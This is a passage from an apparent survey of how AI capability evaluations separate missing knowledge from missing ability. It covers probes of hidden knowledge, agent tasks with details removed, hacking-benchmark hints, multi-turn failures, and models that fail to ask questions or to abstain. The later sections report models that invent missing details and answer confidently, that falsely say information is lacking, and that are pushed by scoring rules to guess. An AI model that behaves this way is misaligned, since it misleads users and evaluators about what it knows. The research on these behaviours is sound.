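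| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall only with reasoning | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0% | 19.0% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

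GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, which newer systems have since overtaken, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But for between a quarter and a third of the facts, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded the fact and did not know it without reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but less than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. In the Gemma family, increasing the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from 1 billion to 27 billion cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures, in which a model has stored a fact but cannot produce it, rose from 13% to 32%.

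Part of the gap comes from the counting rule. Encoding requires success on at least one of two questions, while knowing requires success on all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each question, it would "encode" 99% of the facts and "know" only 66%, although no question was harder than another. Real failures on the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the comparison still exaggerates how much a model has forgotten. The direct questions alone are a fairer measure. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both of the reverse questions for 74%. So it could not reliably recall about a sixth of its encoded facts even when the question ran in the same direction as the original text.

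Comparing rare facts with popular ones shows the problem more clearly, because the same rule applies to both. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

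Reverse questions are a known weakness of language models. One explanation is that a model that learns "A is B" never learns "B is A". The multiple-choice results count against this explanation. When the right answer was among the options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the thirteen models and about equally hard for the other four. This suggests the models had learned the link in both directions but couldn't always produce the name. But multiple choice is weaker evidence than an open answer, because a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without knowing the right one.

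### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The passages average 116 words, long enough to give a model a lot of help. A model that has never seen the fact might infer the answer from the rest of the passage, and the test would then count that inference as memory. In the last section's terms, A* is the best possible accuracy on the passage for a reader who does not already know the fact. Encoding scores are weak evidence that a model has stored the fact unless A* is low.

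Calderon and colleagues kept reasoning off in the encoding test and selected facts that were meant to be hard to guess. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply contain the answers. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so that a model had to be right almost every time, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts.

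These points rule out lucky guessing better than they rule out inference. A strong model is better than a weak one at drawing conclusions from a paragraph, so a tiny model's failure is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could infer. With written reasoning switched off, a model can still make a short inference before producing the next word, and a confident inference will give the same answer eight times out of eight. A more decisive control would use similar passages about events after the models' training data ended. A model could complete those correctly only by inference, so testers could subtract the share it got right. That share would probably be small for a name like Bobby Paterson's and larger for a city or a decade.

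The claim that models store more than they readily produce doesn't depend entirely on the passages. Without a passage, GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly for another 21.5% of the facts once it could reason. It could have recalled those facts or deduced them, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) present evidence for recall in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested models on two sets of factual questions with reasoning on and off. In one set, 903 of the 1,000 questions needed only a single fact. If the main use of reasoning were to combine facts, one would expect it to help more with the remaining, more complicated questions, but there was no sign that it did.

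They then investigated how reasoning helped. In one experiment they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the extra length was useful, presumably because it gave the model more computation before it had to answer, but filler never helped as much as real reasoning. In another experiment they listed the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that linked the question to its answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning off. This recovered most of the benefit. Related facts seem to help the model recall the answer, much as thinking about a school can bring back a classmate's name.

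The related facts that fill Calderon's passages could be bringing out a stored answer in the same way, without the model inferring anything. But an observer can have trouble telling a fact that prompts recall from a premise the model reasons from, and a list of related facts could also support a guess. Models sometimes invented facts during their reasoning, and when they did, their final answers were more likely to be wrong.

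The best models may also be able to recall the 11% to 12% of facts that they failed to recall even with reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning to recall facts by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can improve this reasoning.

### Knowledge inside the model

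All of this evidence comes from a model's answers, but researchers who have its weights can also examine its internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether an answer is correct.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to define hidden knowledge. They collect many possible answers to a question, pair every right answer with every wrong one, and give each answer a score S. Knowledge of the fact is

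K = (pairs in which S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs).

The score can come from outside the model, such as the probability that it would write the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe. If the probe gives a higher K than any outside score, the model has hidden knowledge. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of writing an answer ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" method five, and the probe all eight.

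Across about 1,700 questions and three small models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms than the best outside score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. Under a stricter count, the figure is 7.2%.

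The probe trained on other questions, so its training could not have supplied these facts. It might still have learned general signs of a right answer, but that is less likely because it ranked answers to the same question, and the wrong ones were mostly the model's own plausible mistakes. The right answers in its training examples were also the model's first choices, so a probe that had merely learned to prefer likely answers would have given a low score to an answer that never came up in 1,000 attempts.

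*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap by letting a probe choose among 30 answers to each question. In one small model, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error, including questions the model usually got wrong. But a probe trained on one kind of task seldom beat the model's own output probabilities on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. There may be no general signal of truth for a probe to read, so one that works for trivia can't be trusted to find hidden knowledge of chemistry or code without retraining. Both studies used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and outside testers can't run probes on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

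Hidden knowledge is not yet a capability in the conditional sense. A model that attempts a question 1,000 times and never gives the right answer can't answer it under those conditions, however well a probe ranks the answer. The model and probe together can do a little more. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose from 1,000 generated answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been on the list, but only someone who already knew the answer could have added it. This knowledge is therefore out of reach for an ordinary user. A developer relying on a model's ignorance of something dangerous has more reason to worry, because a better prompt or a little training may be enough to draw out a fact already in the weights.

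## Experiments that change what the model is told

A tester who thinks the billing agent failed because it wasn't given the refund policy can give it the policy and rerun the evaluation. If the model, the tools, the 20-step limit and the hidden test all stay the same, any improvement beyond chance must come from the added text. The tester doesn't need to look inside the model or work out the best possible score.

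### One change at a time

Let A(X) be the agent's accuracy with information X, and A(X, Z) its accuracy when the tester adds a further piece Z. The effect of Z is

Δ = A(X, Z) − A(X).

Suppose the agent passes 20 of 100 versions of the billing task without the policy and 80 with it. Δ is 60 points, so the agent lacked information and can usually do the job when given the policy. The remaining 20 failures must have another cause.

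These experiments are informative if the score changes, but an unchanged score has several possible explanations. If the agent passes only 22 versions with the policy, the policy may have told it nothing new. But the agent may also have been unable to follow the code, or 20 steps may have been too few, and either obstacle would hide the policy's benefit.

It also helps to count how many tasks change in each direction. If 15 of 100 tasks go from fail to pass and 5 go from pass to fail, Δ is 10 points, but the added text may have caused the 5 new failures. Because outputs vary, the tester has to repeat each task with and without the added text to tell harm from chance.

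Testers can also do the reverse and remove information from a task that the agent can do. Because they know in advance what causes the new failures, this is a good way to learn how an agent behaves when it lacks information.

### Removing details from tasks that agents can do

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a procedure for removing information from existing agent tests. They applied it to MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of software tools), TheAgentCompany (which simulates office work at a software company) and SWE-Bench Pro. So that failures would not simply reflect tasks too hard for the agent, they chose MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro tasks that each of three leading models had solved at least once in three attempts. Few of the office tasks met that standard, so they accepted office tasks on which the models completed at least half of the intermediate goals on average.

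A language model then split each task's instructions into small pieces and labelled them as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or background. It also scored each piece at 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: how badly the task would fail without it, and how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal was

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

One office task asks for a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells, colour code #87CEEB, and horizontally centred values. Pu and colleagues could delete such details, replace them with vague words ("a specific shade of blue") or replace them with generic ones ("an appropriate color"). A model's opinion that a detail is critical may be wrong, so they then ran agents several times on each altered task and classified it by what happened:

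- Outcome-critical: every run fails.
- Divergent: some runs succeed, and the runs end in different states.
- Benign: every run succeeds, so the agent can infer what is missing.
- New task: every run fails the original test in the same way, and a language model judges that the agents completed the task as now worded.

Pu and colleagues discarded the last class of cases, in which an agent fails the original test despite doing what the changed instructions ask. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user fails the original test, but it had all the information the new request required.

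In a trial on the office tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, deletion produced 233 altered tasks: 146 outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The agent solved fewer tasks after vague replacement (19.2%) than after generic replacement (27.5%) or deletion (29.6%). Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a complete gap may be easier to notice. In the spreadsheet example, the vague version contains more information than the version with the deletion, since it still mentions blue. If that is typical, the amount of missing information can't fully explain the failures.

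The final set has 285 tasks, all altered by deleting details. The next table gives the average share of tasks that the tested models solved at least once in three attempts. In the last column, agents could question a simulated user, a language model that knew the deleted details and answered only questions about them.

| Test | Full instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent may ask |
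|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, letting agents ask questions recovered a little over half of the loss. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 100% to 47% and recovered to 78%. Agents recovered much less on the office tasks. They often could not finish those tasks even with full instructions, so getting an answer to a question would often not have been enough.

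The drop is probably somewhat overstated for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They score 100% on the intact MCP-Atlas tasks because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that these three had solved. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a second set of runs would score a little lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to select the tasks, so their results are a fairer measure. Their scores still fell sharply, from 87% to 39% for Sonnet and from 93% to 44% for Flash.

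Models solved fewer tasks when more details were removed. On average, the five models solved about 50% of MCP-Atlas tasks with one detail missing and 39% with two. When agents could ask questions, they solved 71% and 73%, so removing a second detail no longer lowered the success rate. This is what one would expect if the missing details caused the failures. The success rate also depended on the kind of detail removed. Models solved 75% to 92% of the MCP-Atlas tasks that lacked background information, though there were few of these, and at most 49% of those that lacked part of the goal, a constraint or an input.

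A detail that one model needs may be unnecessary for another. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking and 71% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% and 48%, respectively. Sonnet may have inferred the missing details from the code or remembered them from training. "Outcome-critical" therefore describes how certain agents fared in certain runs, and the same gap could be benign for a stronger agent.

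In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed a broader range of information from prompts for professional work. GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a report from a set of files, and experts compare each result with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The shortened prompts averaged 42% of their original length and no longer explained where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with these prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it struggled to work out the context.

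That result supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret, because the short prompts left out both the location of a figure and advice on how to approach the problem. The location is a fact that an agent can search for, while the advice is closer to a method, and an agent that needs it may lack skill. The drop doesn't show how much each omission contributed.

### Hints and guided steps

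Adding information is the older approach, and researchers first used it widely on hacking tests, where early agents failed so often that the total score was not very informative. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional security competitions. In each, the agent must find a weakness in a system and use it to obtain a secret string called a flag. Without help, none of the eight models tested solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours.

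Zhang and colleagues split each task into a series of questions to see how far the agents got. The last question asks for the flag. One task is a login page protected by a password and a one-time code. The agent has to say which file contains the login details, which file contains the faulty check of the one-time code, which operator causes the fault and what type of value gets past the check, and then produce the flag. The final question has the same answer as the whole task, so testers can compare success with and without the earlier questions as guidance. They can also give partial credit for answering those questions.

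An agent that gets the flag only with guiding questions can carry out the attack but didn't find the way to it alone. It is less clear whether the agent lacked information or skill, because the files already contained everything it needed. The questions mainly tell it where to look and in what order, which a skilled attacker would work out.

The questions can also give away answers. In one run on the login task, GPT-4o named the wrong file when asked where the fault was. The next question was about the operator in "google2fa.php", the file it had failed to identify. GPT-4o answered the remaining questions correctly and got the flag, scoring four out of five. That run counts as a guided success, although the test supplied the one answer the agent got wrong. Guided runs also have a separate step limit for each question, so they may allow more steps in total.

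In its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind measured how much help an agent needed by counting the bits of information that a human expert had to supply before the agent succeeded. A yes-or-no comparison of guided and unguided runs doesn't show this amount. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so if an expert has to step in three times and picks the best of four proposed actions each time, the help amounts to 3 × 2 = 6 bits. An agent that needs no help scores zero. A falling score across generations of models would show progress even if all of them still failed without help.

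The measure is useful for tracking progress but less useful for diagnosing why an agent failed. It counts two bits that identify the refund rule the same as two bits that identify the right function to edit, though the agent lacked a fact in the first case and couldn't trace the code in the second. The total also depends on the expert, since a better one may need fewer interventions to get the agent to the goal.

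More recent tests let agents collect the information themselves. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has agents play a little-known board game with 21 possible objectives, taking notes as they go. One experiment compares agents that play ten games with agents that play only two, scoring each on the better of its last two games. The difference measures what the agents learned from the eight extra games. In mid-2026 it was around zero or negative, but Claude Opus 5.5 has since gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models have gained two or three.

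The early results left open whether agents could play well with the right knowledge. An outside audit found that agents let their notes fill up with anecdotes and failed to correct contradictions, so they may have seen what they needed and lost it. Epoch AI wrote a strategy guide, which it calls an "answer sheet", with a recommended deck and steps to follow. If an agent plays well with the guide but not after practice, it can use the knowledge but has failed to gather or keep it.

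### The same information in pieces

The form in which information arrives can also cause failures, even when the information is complete. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing only how an instruction reached the model. In one of their arithmetic problems, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to collect 60. They split the problem into five short statements, starting with the question of how long it will be before he is ready.

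Each model received the problem as the original text, as all the short statements joined in a single prompt, or as the statements given one at a time over several turns by a simulated user. The joined version is the important control, because scores would fall there too if rewording had lost some information.

Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and arithmetic, and repeated every task ten times. When the task was split into statements that were given together, the models kept on average 95% of their score on the original text, but they lost 39% of it when the statements were spread over a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.4% on the coding tasks with the original text, 95.7% with the statements together and 68.1% in conversation. On database queries, o3's scores in the same three conditions were 92.0%, 83.3% and 35.4%.

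The models even had an advantage in the conversations. On tasks marked right or wrong, the conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so a model could give wrong answers early and still pass. By the last turn, the model had also received everything in the joined prompt. Neither missing information nor a general inability to do the tasks can explain most of the drop.

Laban and colleagues separated a model's best performance from its consistency. For the ten scores S on one task, they define

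aptitude = 90th percentile of S,

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Moving the tasks into a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. On a typical task, a good run scored about 50 points higher than a bad one. A tester who ran each task only once would see many failures and might conclude that the model lacked the ability, even though another run would often have succeeded.

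Judging from the transcripts, models seem to have done worse in conversation because they tended to offer a full solution before they had all the details, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that solution when the details arrived. In a further experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues ended the conversation with a message that restated every detail. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o had scored 90.9% with the joined statements in a single message and 59.1% in conversation. The restatement raised the conversation score to 76.6%, still 14 points below the score for nearly the same message with no conversation before it. Something in the earlier turns therefore lowered the score, most likely the model's own wrong answers.

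All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Few real users reveal one detail per turn, but in a smaller experiment with the two GPT-4o models, splitting an instruction into just two parts made them much less reliable. An agent that reads the refund policy after writing half of the fix is in a similar position. Evaluators should rerun it with the policy provided at the start before concluding that it can't use the policy.

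### Everything supplied and still a failure

CL-bench is the clearest example of models failing with full information. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts containing knowledge that would not have been in the models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks based on these contexts. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of work. A language model checks each answer against a list of yes-or-no requirements, averaging 16.6 per task, and the answer passes only if it meets them all.

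GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. On a random sample of 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed, it solved 0.9%, so nearly all its successes depended on the context rather than on memory or guessing. But it still failed about three-quarters of the tasks when the context contained everything it needed.

The way GPT-5.1 failed doesn't show whether it can learn from a long document. Of its wrong answers, 55.3% ignored something in the context, 61.5% misapplied something and 35.3% broke a format rule, and many did more than one of these. These labels describe what went wrong in the answer, and a weak prompt could produce the same errors as a missing ability. In a few cases the model refused to answer, usually saying there was not enough information, so a model's report that something is missing can be false.

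The strict scoring rule also lowers the result. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements would meet all of them only 24% of the time. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 at a medium reasoning setting met 76% of the individual requirements but solved 22.55% of the tasks. Only 281 of the roughly 1,470 failed tasks missed exactly one requirement, and the paper's averages imply that a failed answer met about 64% of its requirements, so calling most of the failures near misses, as they do, is too generous.

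Of the requirements the model missed, at least 55% test whether an answer follows a local rule, and only 23% clearly test whether it states the right facts. The rest are ambiguous. In one example, the user asks the model to log anomalies in a stream of events. Under a rule in the context, if an event number is missing, the log must contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning". An answer that notices the missing number but leaves out the flag fails.

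Such rules would be unfair if only the grader knew them, but Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of them to the context. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's request alone, and the request didn't include an instruction to look for them in the context. None of twelve existing methods, including better document search and self-correction, raised the success rate by more than 0.8 points.

Zhong and colleagues then asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules before answering, without showing it the grader's requirements. Its lists still covered 94.4% of the local rules (62.5% strongly and 31.9% in part). Answering with the list raised success from 22.55% to 26.09%. When the model also checked its draft against the list and repaired the faults, success reached 28.14%. Gemini 3 Pro improved by a similar amount, from 16.14% to 22.31%.

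The context was the same throughout, so inability can't explain all of GPT-5.1's original failures. The gain of 5.6 points means that the same weights solved a net total of about 106 more tasks when the model worked differently. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high had a smaller effect of the same kind, increasing its score from 21.2% to 23.7% in Dou and colleagues' tests.

Most tasks still failed, though, and GPT-5.1's own list covered 83% of the requirements it still missed. It had found these rules, at least in part, but did not follow them. That makes a real limit more plausible, perhaps in following many rules at once, but doesn't prove one, because a better checking procedure or some training might elicit better performance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also date from late 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do with a full context.

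### When longer inputs do harm

Adding a document can lower a model's score even if the document is useful, because the model has more to read. On CL-bench, most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of the tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. The short and long contexts came with different tasks, and a long manual probably comes with harder questions than a short one, so these results don't show how much of the drop is due to length.

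Epoch AI's board game is a closer comparison because the same models played the same game with different limits on how much text they could see. When the record of play reaches the limit, the software replaces it with a summary. Epoch AI tested five models with a limit of 250,000 tokens and with a limit near each model's maximum, usually 880,000 or more. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The other three scored 0.4 to 4.3 points higher with the lower limit.

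Keeping more of the record therefore hurt one model and helped another. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a lower limit also means more summaries, which can lose facts or make the important ones easier to find. A cleaner control for the billing agent would add an irrelevant document as long as the refund policy, such as the company's travel rules. If the agent's score falls from 20% to 15% with the travel rules and rises to 80% with the refund policy, then the added length lowered the score by about 5 points and the policy's content raised it by about 65.

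### Giveaways, reminders and extra work

A hint may raise the score without showing that the agent can do the task. If the tester adds a worked example in which a customer who cancels on the 10th gets $18 back, the agent can copy the $18. The guided hacking run had the same weakness when a question named the faulty file. Testers can reduce this problem by checking that no hint contains the answer and by scoring the agent on cases the hint doesn't cover, such as a customer who cancels on the 23rd.

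Added text can also direct the agent's attention. A refund policy in the instructions gives the agent the rule, but it is also a cue that refunds matter and that the test may check them. A general reminder to handle refunds carefully might have had part of the same effect. If the tester has the agent write a list, check its draft and repair it, the agent gets more computation as well as more information.

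Zhong and colleagues ran controls for these possibilities on all of CL-bench. The table shows GPT-5.1's success rate when different lists of rules were added to the task and its full context, with and without the extra checking and repair steps.

| List of rules added | No checking | With checking and repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.55% | 24.32% |
| A list made for another task | 19.80% | 22.00% |
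| One generic list for every task | 23.80% | 24.00% |
| A list made from the context, without examples | 25.01% | 26.67% |
| A list made from the context, after examples from other tasks | 26.09% | 28.14% |

Shuffling the lists between tasks tests whether any list would help. It lowered the score, so the gain depends on having the right rules. The generic list is a better comparison, because shuffled lists give the model rules to follow that don't apply. Without checking, the generic list raised success by 1.25 points, about a third of the gain from the best lists. Some of the best lists' benefit may therefore come from a general reminder, but the share is uncertain because repeated runs of the whole test differed by around a point.

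Checking and repair without a list scored 24.32%, so the extra work accounts for perhaps 1.8 points of the 5.6-point gain. Zhong and colleagues also tried five other methods that used a comparable amount of computation, such as letting the model criticise its answer freely or taking a majority vote. These scored between 22.67% and 24.67%, and the full method scored 3.5 points higher than the best of them.

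Even here, the information was not constant, because GPT-5.1 saw example lists from other tasks before writing its own, and those could have taught it what sort of rules graders tend to check. Without the examples, the full method reached 26.67%. That 4.1-point gain over the plain baseline is the fairer estimate of what the model could do with only the original context. The order of work also mattered, since checking and repair brought the score to only 23.67% when the model answered first and made the list afterwards.

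No study here uses every control. LHAW let agents ask questions only when details were missing, so their scores with questions may partly reflect the benefit of having a user to talk to. GPT-5.2 solved 88% of the intact SWE-Bench Pro tasks and, when it could ask questions, 91% of the altered ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but giving agents the same user on intact tasks would show whether having a user helps even when no details are missing.

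Changing the input helps to show whether a model is trying, and it can also show whether the model is using a document it was given. CL-bench's experts did something similar when they altered real facts so that a model relying on its training would answer incorrectly. The billing company can run this test by raising the fee in its refund policy from $5 to $8. An agent that is applying the policy will then pay each customer $3 less.

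## Failing to ask for missing information

A programmer who can't find the refund policy will usually ask somebody. If the billing company lets its agent message a manager, the agent could do the same. Its failure is then harder to classify, because the policy was missing from its context but one question would have supplied it. Even when agents could question a simulated user in Pu and colleagues' experiments, they recovered only some of their lost successes.

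### Four steps from gap to answer

To get the refund right by asking, the agent has to notice that the files don't settle the rule, identify what would settle it, choose to ask, and use the reply correctly. If we ignore lucky guesses and assume that the manager answers correctly, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(identifies) × P(asks) × P(uses the reply),

where each probability assumes success at the steps before it. An agent that manages each step 80% of the time gets the refund right only 41% of the time.

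Noticing, identifying and using are abilities. Asking is mostly a disposition, because an agent that knows what is missing can easily write a one-line message to a manager. A tester can examine each step separately:

| Step | Kind | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the gap | Ability | Ask the agent whether the files settle the refund rule |
| Identifying what would fill it | Ability | Tell the agent that one fact is missing and have it name the fact |
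| Choosing to seek it | Disposition | Watch whether the agent asks unprompted when it can notice and identify the gap |
| Using the reply | Ability | Supply the policy and check the fix |

Asking an agent whether a task is missing information is an imperfect test of whether it notices the gap, because the question prompts it to look. An agent may spot the gap when asked and still overlook it while editing code.

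### Finding the right question

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify a missing fact. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to say how many she has now. It can't, because the problem doesn't give the starting number. Each problem consists of variables, constraints that link them, some known values and a target. A problem is underspecified if the constraints and known values don't determine the target. The model picks a question from a list, and a program can work out which questions are right because one more value is always enough to determine the target.

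The problems are school mathematics (in words or as equations), logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, and plans for stacking blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown. Some planning problems need no question, and the right choice is then to say so. Four of the models chose correctly this often, without worked examples:

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths as equations | Maths in words |
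|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

The mathematics problems are much smaller, averaging 3.5 variables compared with 38 in the logic puzzles and 46 in the planning problems. The harder problems still contain enough information to find the right question, since a simple search program that looked ten levels deep got 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems right.

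To check whether the models were just bad at logic and planning, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve in at least one complete version. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems this way, but picked the right question for only 53.8% of them. This makes sense because solving one version requires only one plan, while finding out whether it matters that block D is on block B requires a model to plan for both possibilities and see whether the plans differ.

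The same check is much weaker for the logic puzzles. Their answers are true or false, and a puzzle was kept if the model solved any one of several versions, so a model could pass the check by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed it on 1,101 of 1,150 puzzles but chose the right question for 0.1% of them. The planning results are therefore better evidence that a model can solve a problem without being able to tell what is missing from it.

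Li and colleagues also tested whether models notice that information is missing, by mixing complete and incomplete problems and letting models reply "not sure". About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave that reply on only 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.7% of them. Skill at noticing a gap was only weakly related to skill at identifying what was missing, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.29. This supports treating noticing and identifying as separate steps, although noisy scores would also weaken the correlation, and a model might notice a gap and guess anyway. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

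### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Asking for more information doesn't help with some unanswerable questions, such as those nobody knows the answer to. The model should then abstain, which means giving no definite answer and, ideally, explaining why. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a detail, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Pointing out the missing weight counts as abstaining.

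Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, which did very well on some datasets but almost never abstained on one set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two models trained for reasoning with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention the same or made it worse.

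The written reasoning often contained doubt, or a note that something was missing, before the model invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This suggests that in some of these failures the model detected the gap but did not act on it. However, doubt in the reasoning is an unreliable sign that the model detected a gap. One of the two reasoning models had training that encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, and when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the reasoning as abstention, they got more false alarms on answerable questions.

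Models abstained more often, with little increase in false alarms, when a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) described when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this repairs an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right about the failures that remained, but the models were already capable of abstaining in the cases the prompt fixed, since it changed no weights and supplied none of the missing facts. However, the prompt may have helped the models notice gaps as well as act on them, so the improvement doesn't show that disposition alone was at fault. The judge that classified the answers, a small language model, agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

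### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common scoring rules encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining whenever its guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and admits that it doesn't know the other 30. Another model knows the same 70 answers but guesses the rest, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. On average it scores 76 and makes 24 false statements. A developer who picks the model with the higher score, or trains a model to raise its score, will favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates,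 all wrong.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > k / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if it loses three points, only when it is more than 75% sure. The billing agent's one-in-four guess at the refund rule earns 0.25 points on average under the usual scoring, but loses half a point on average if the scoring deducts a point for errors.

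This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much guessing the scoring causes, but AbstentionBench has some evidence that fits it. In Tülu, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, abstention fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Scoring is probably not the only cause, though, because abstention on questions with missing context had already fallen sharply at an earlier stage, when the model learned to imitate example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples included few such questions.

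For an agent, a penalty is also only part of the remedy. If nobody is there to answer questions during a test, an agent that stops to ask scores zero, just like one that fails. The tester has to provide someone who answers, so that asking can lead to a correct fix.

Asking also has a cost, so an agent that never guesses is not ideal either. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, propose choosing between a question and an answer so as to minimise

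E[M] + λC,

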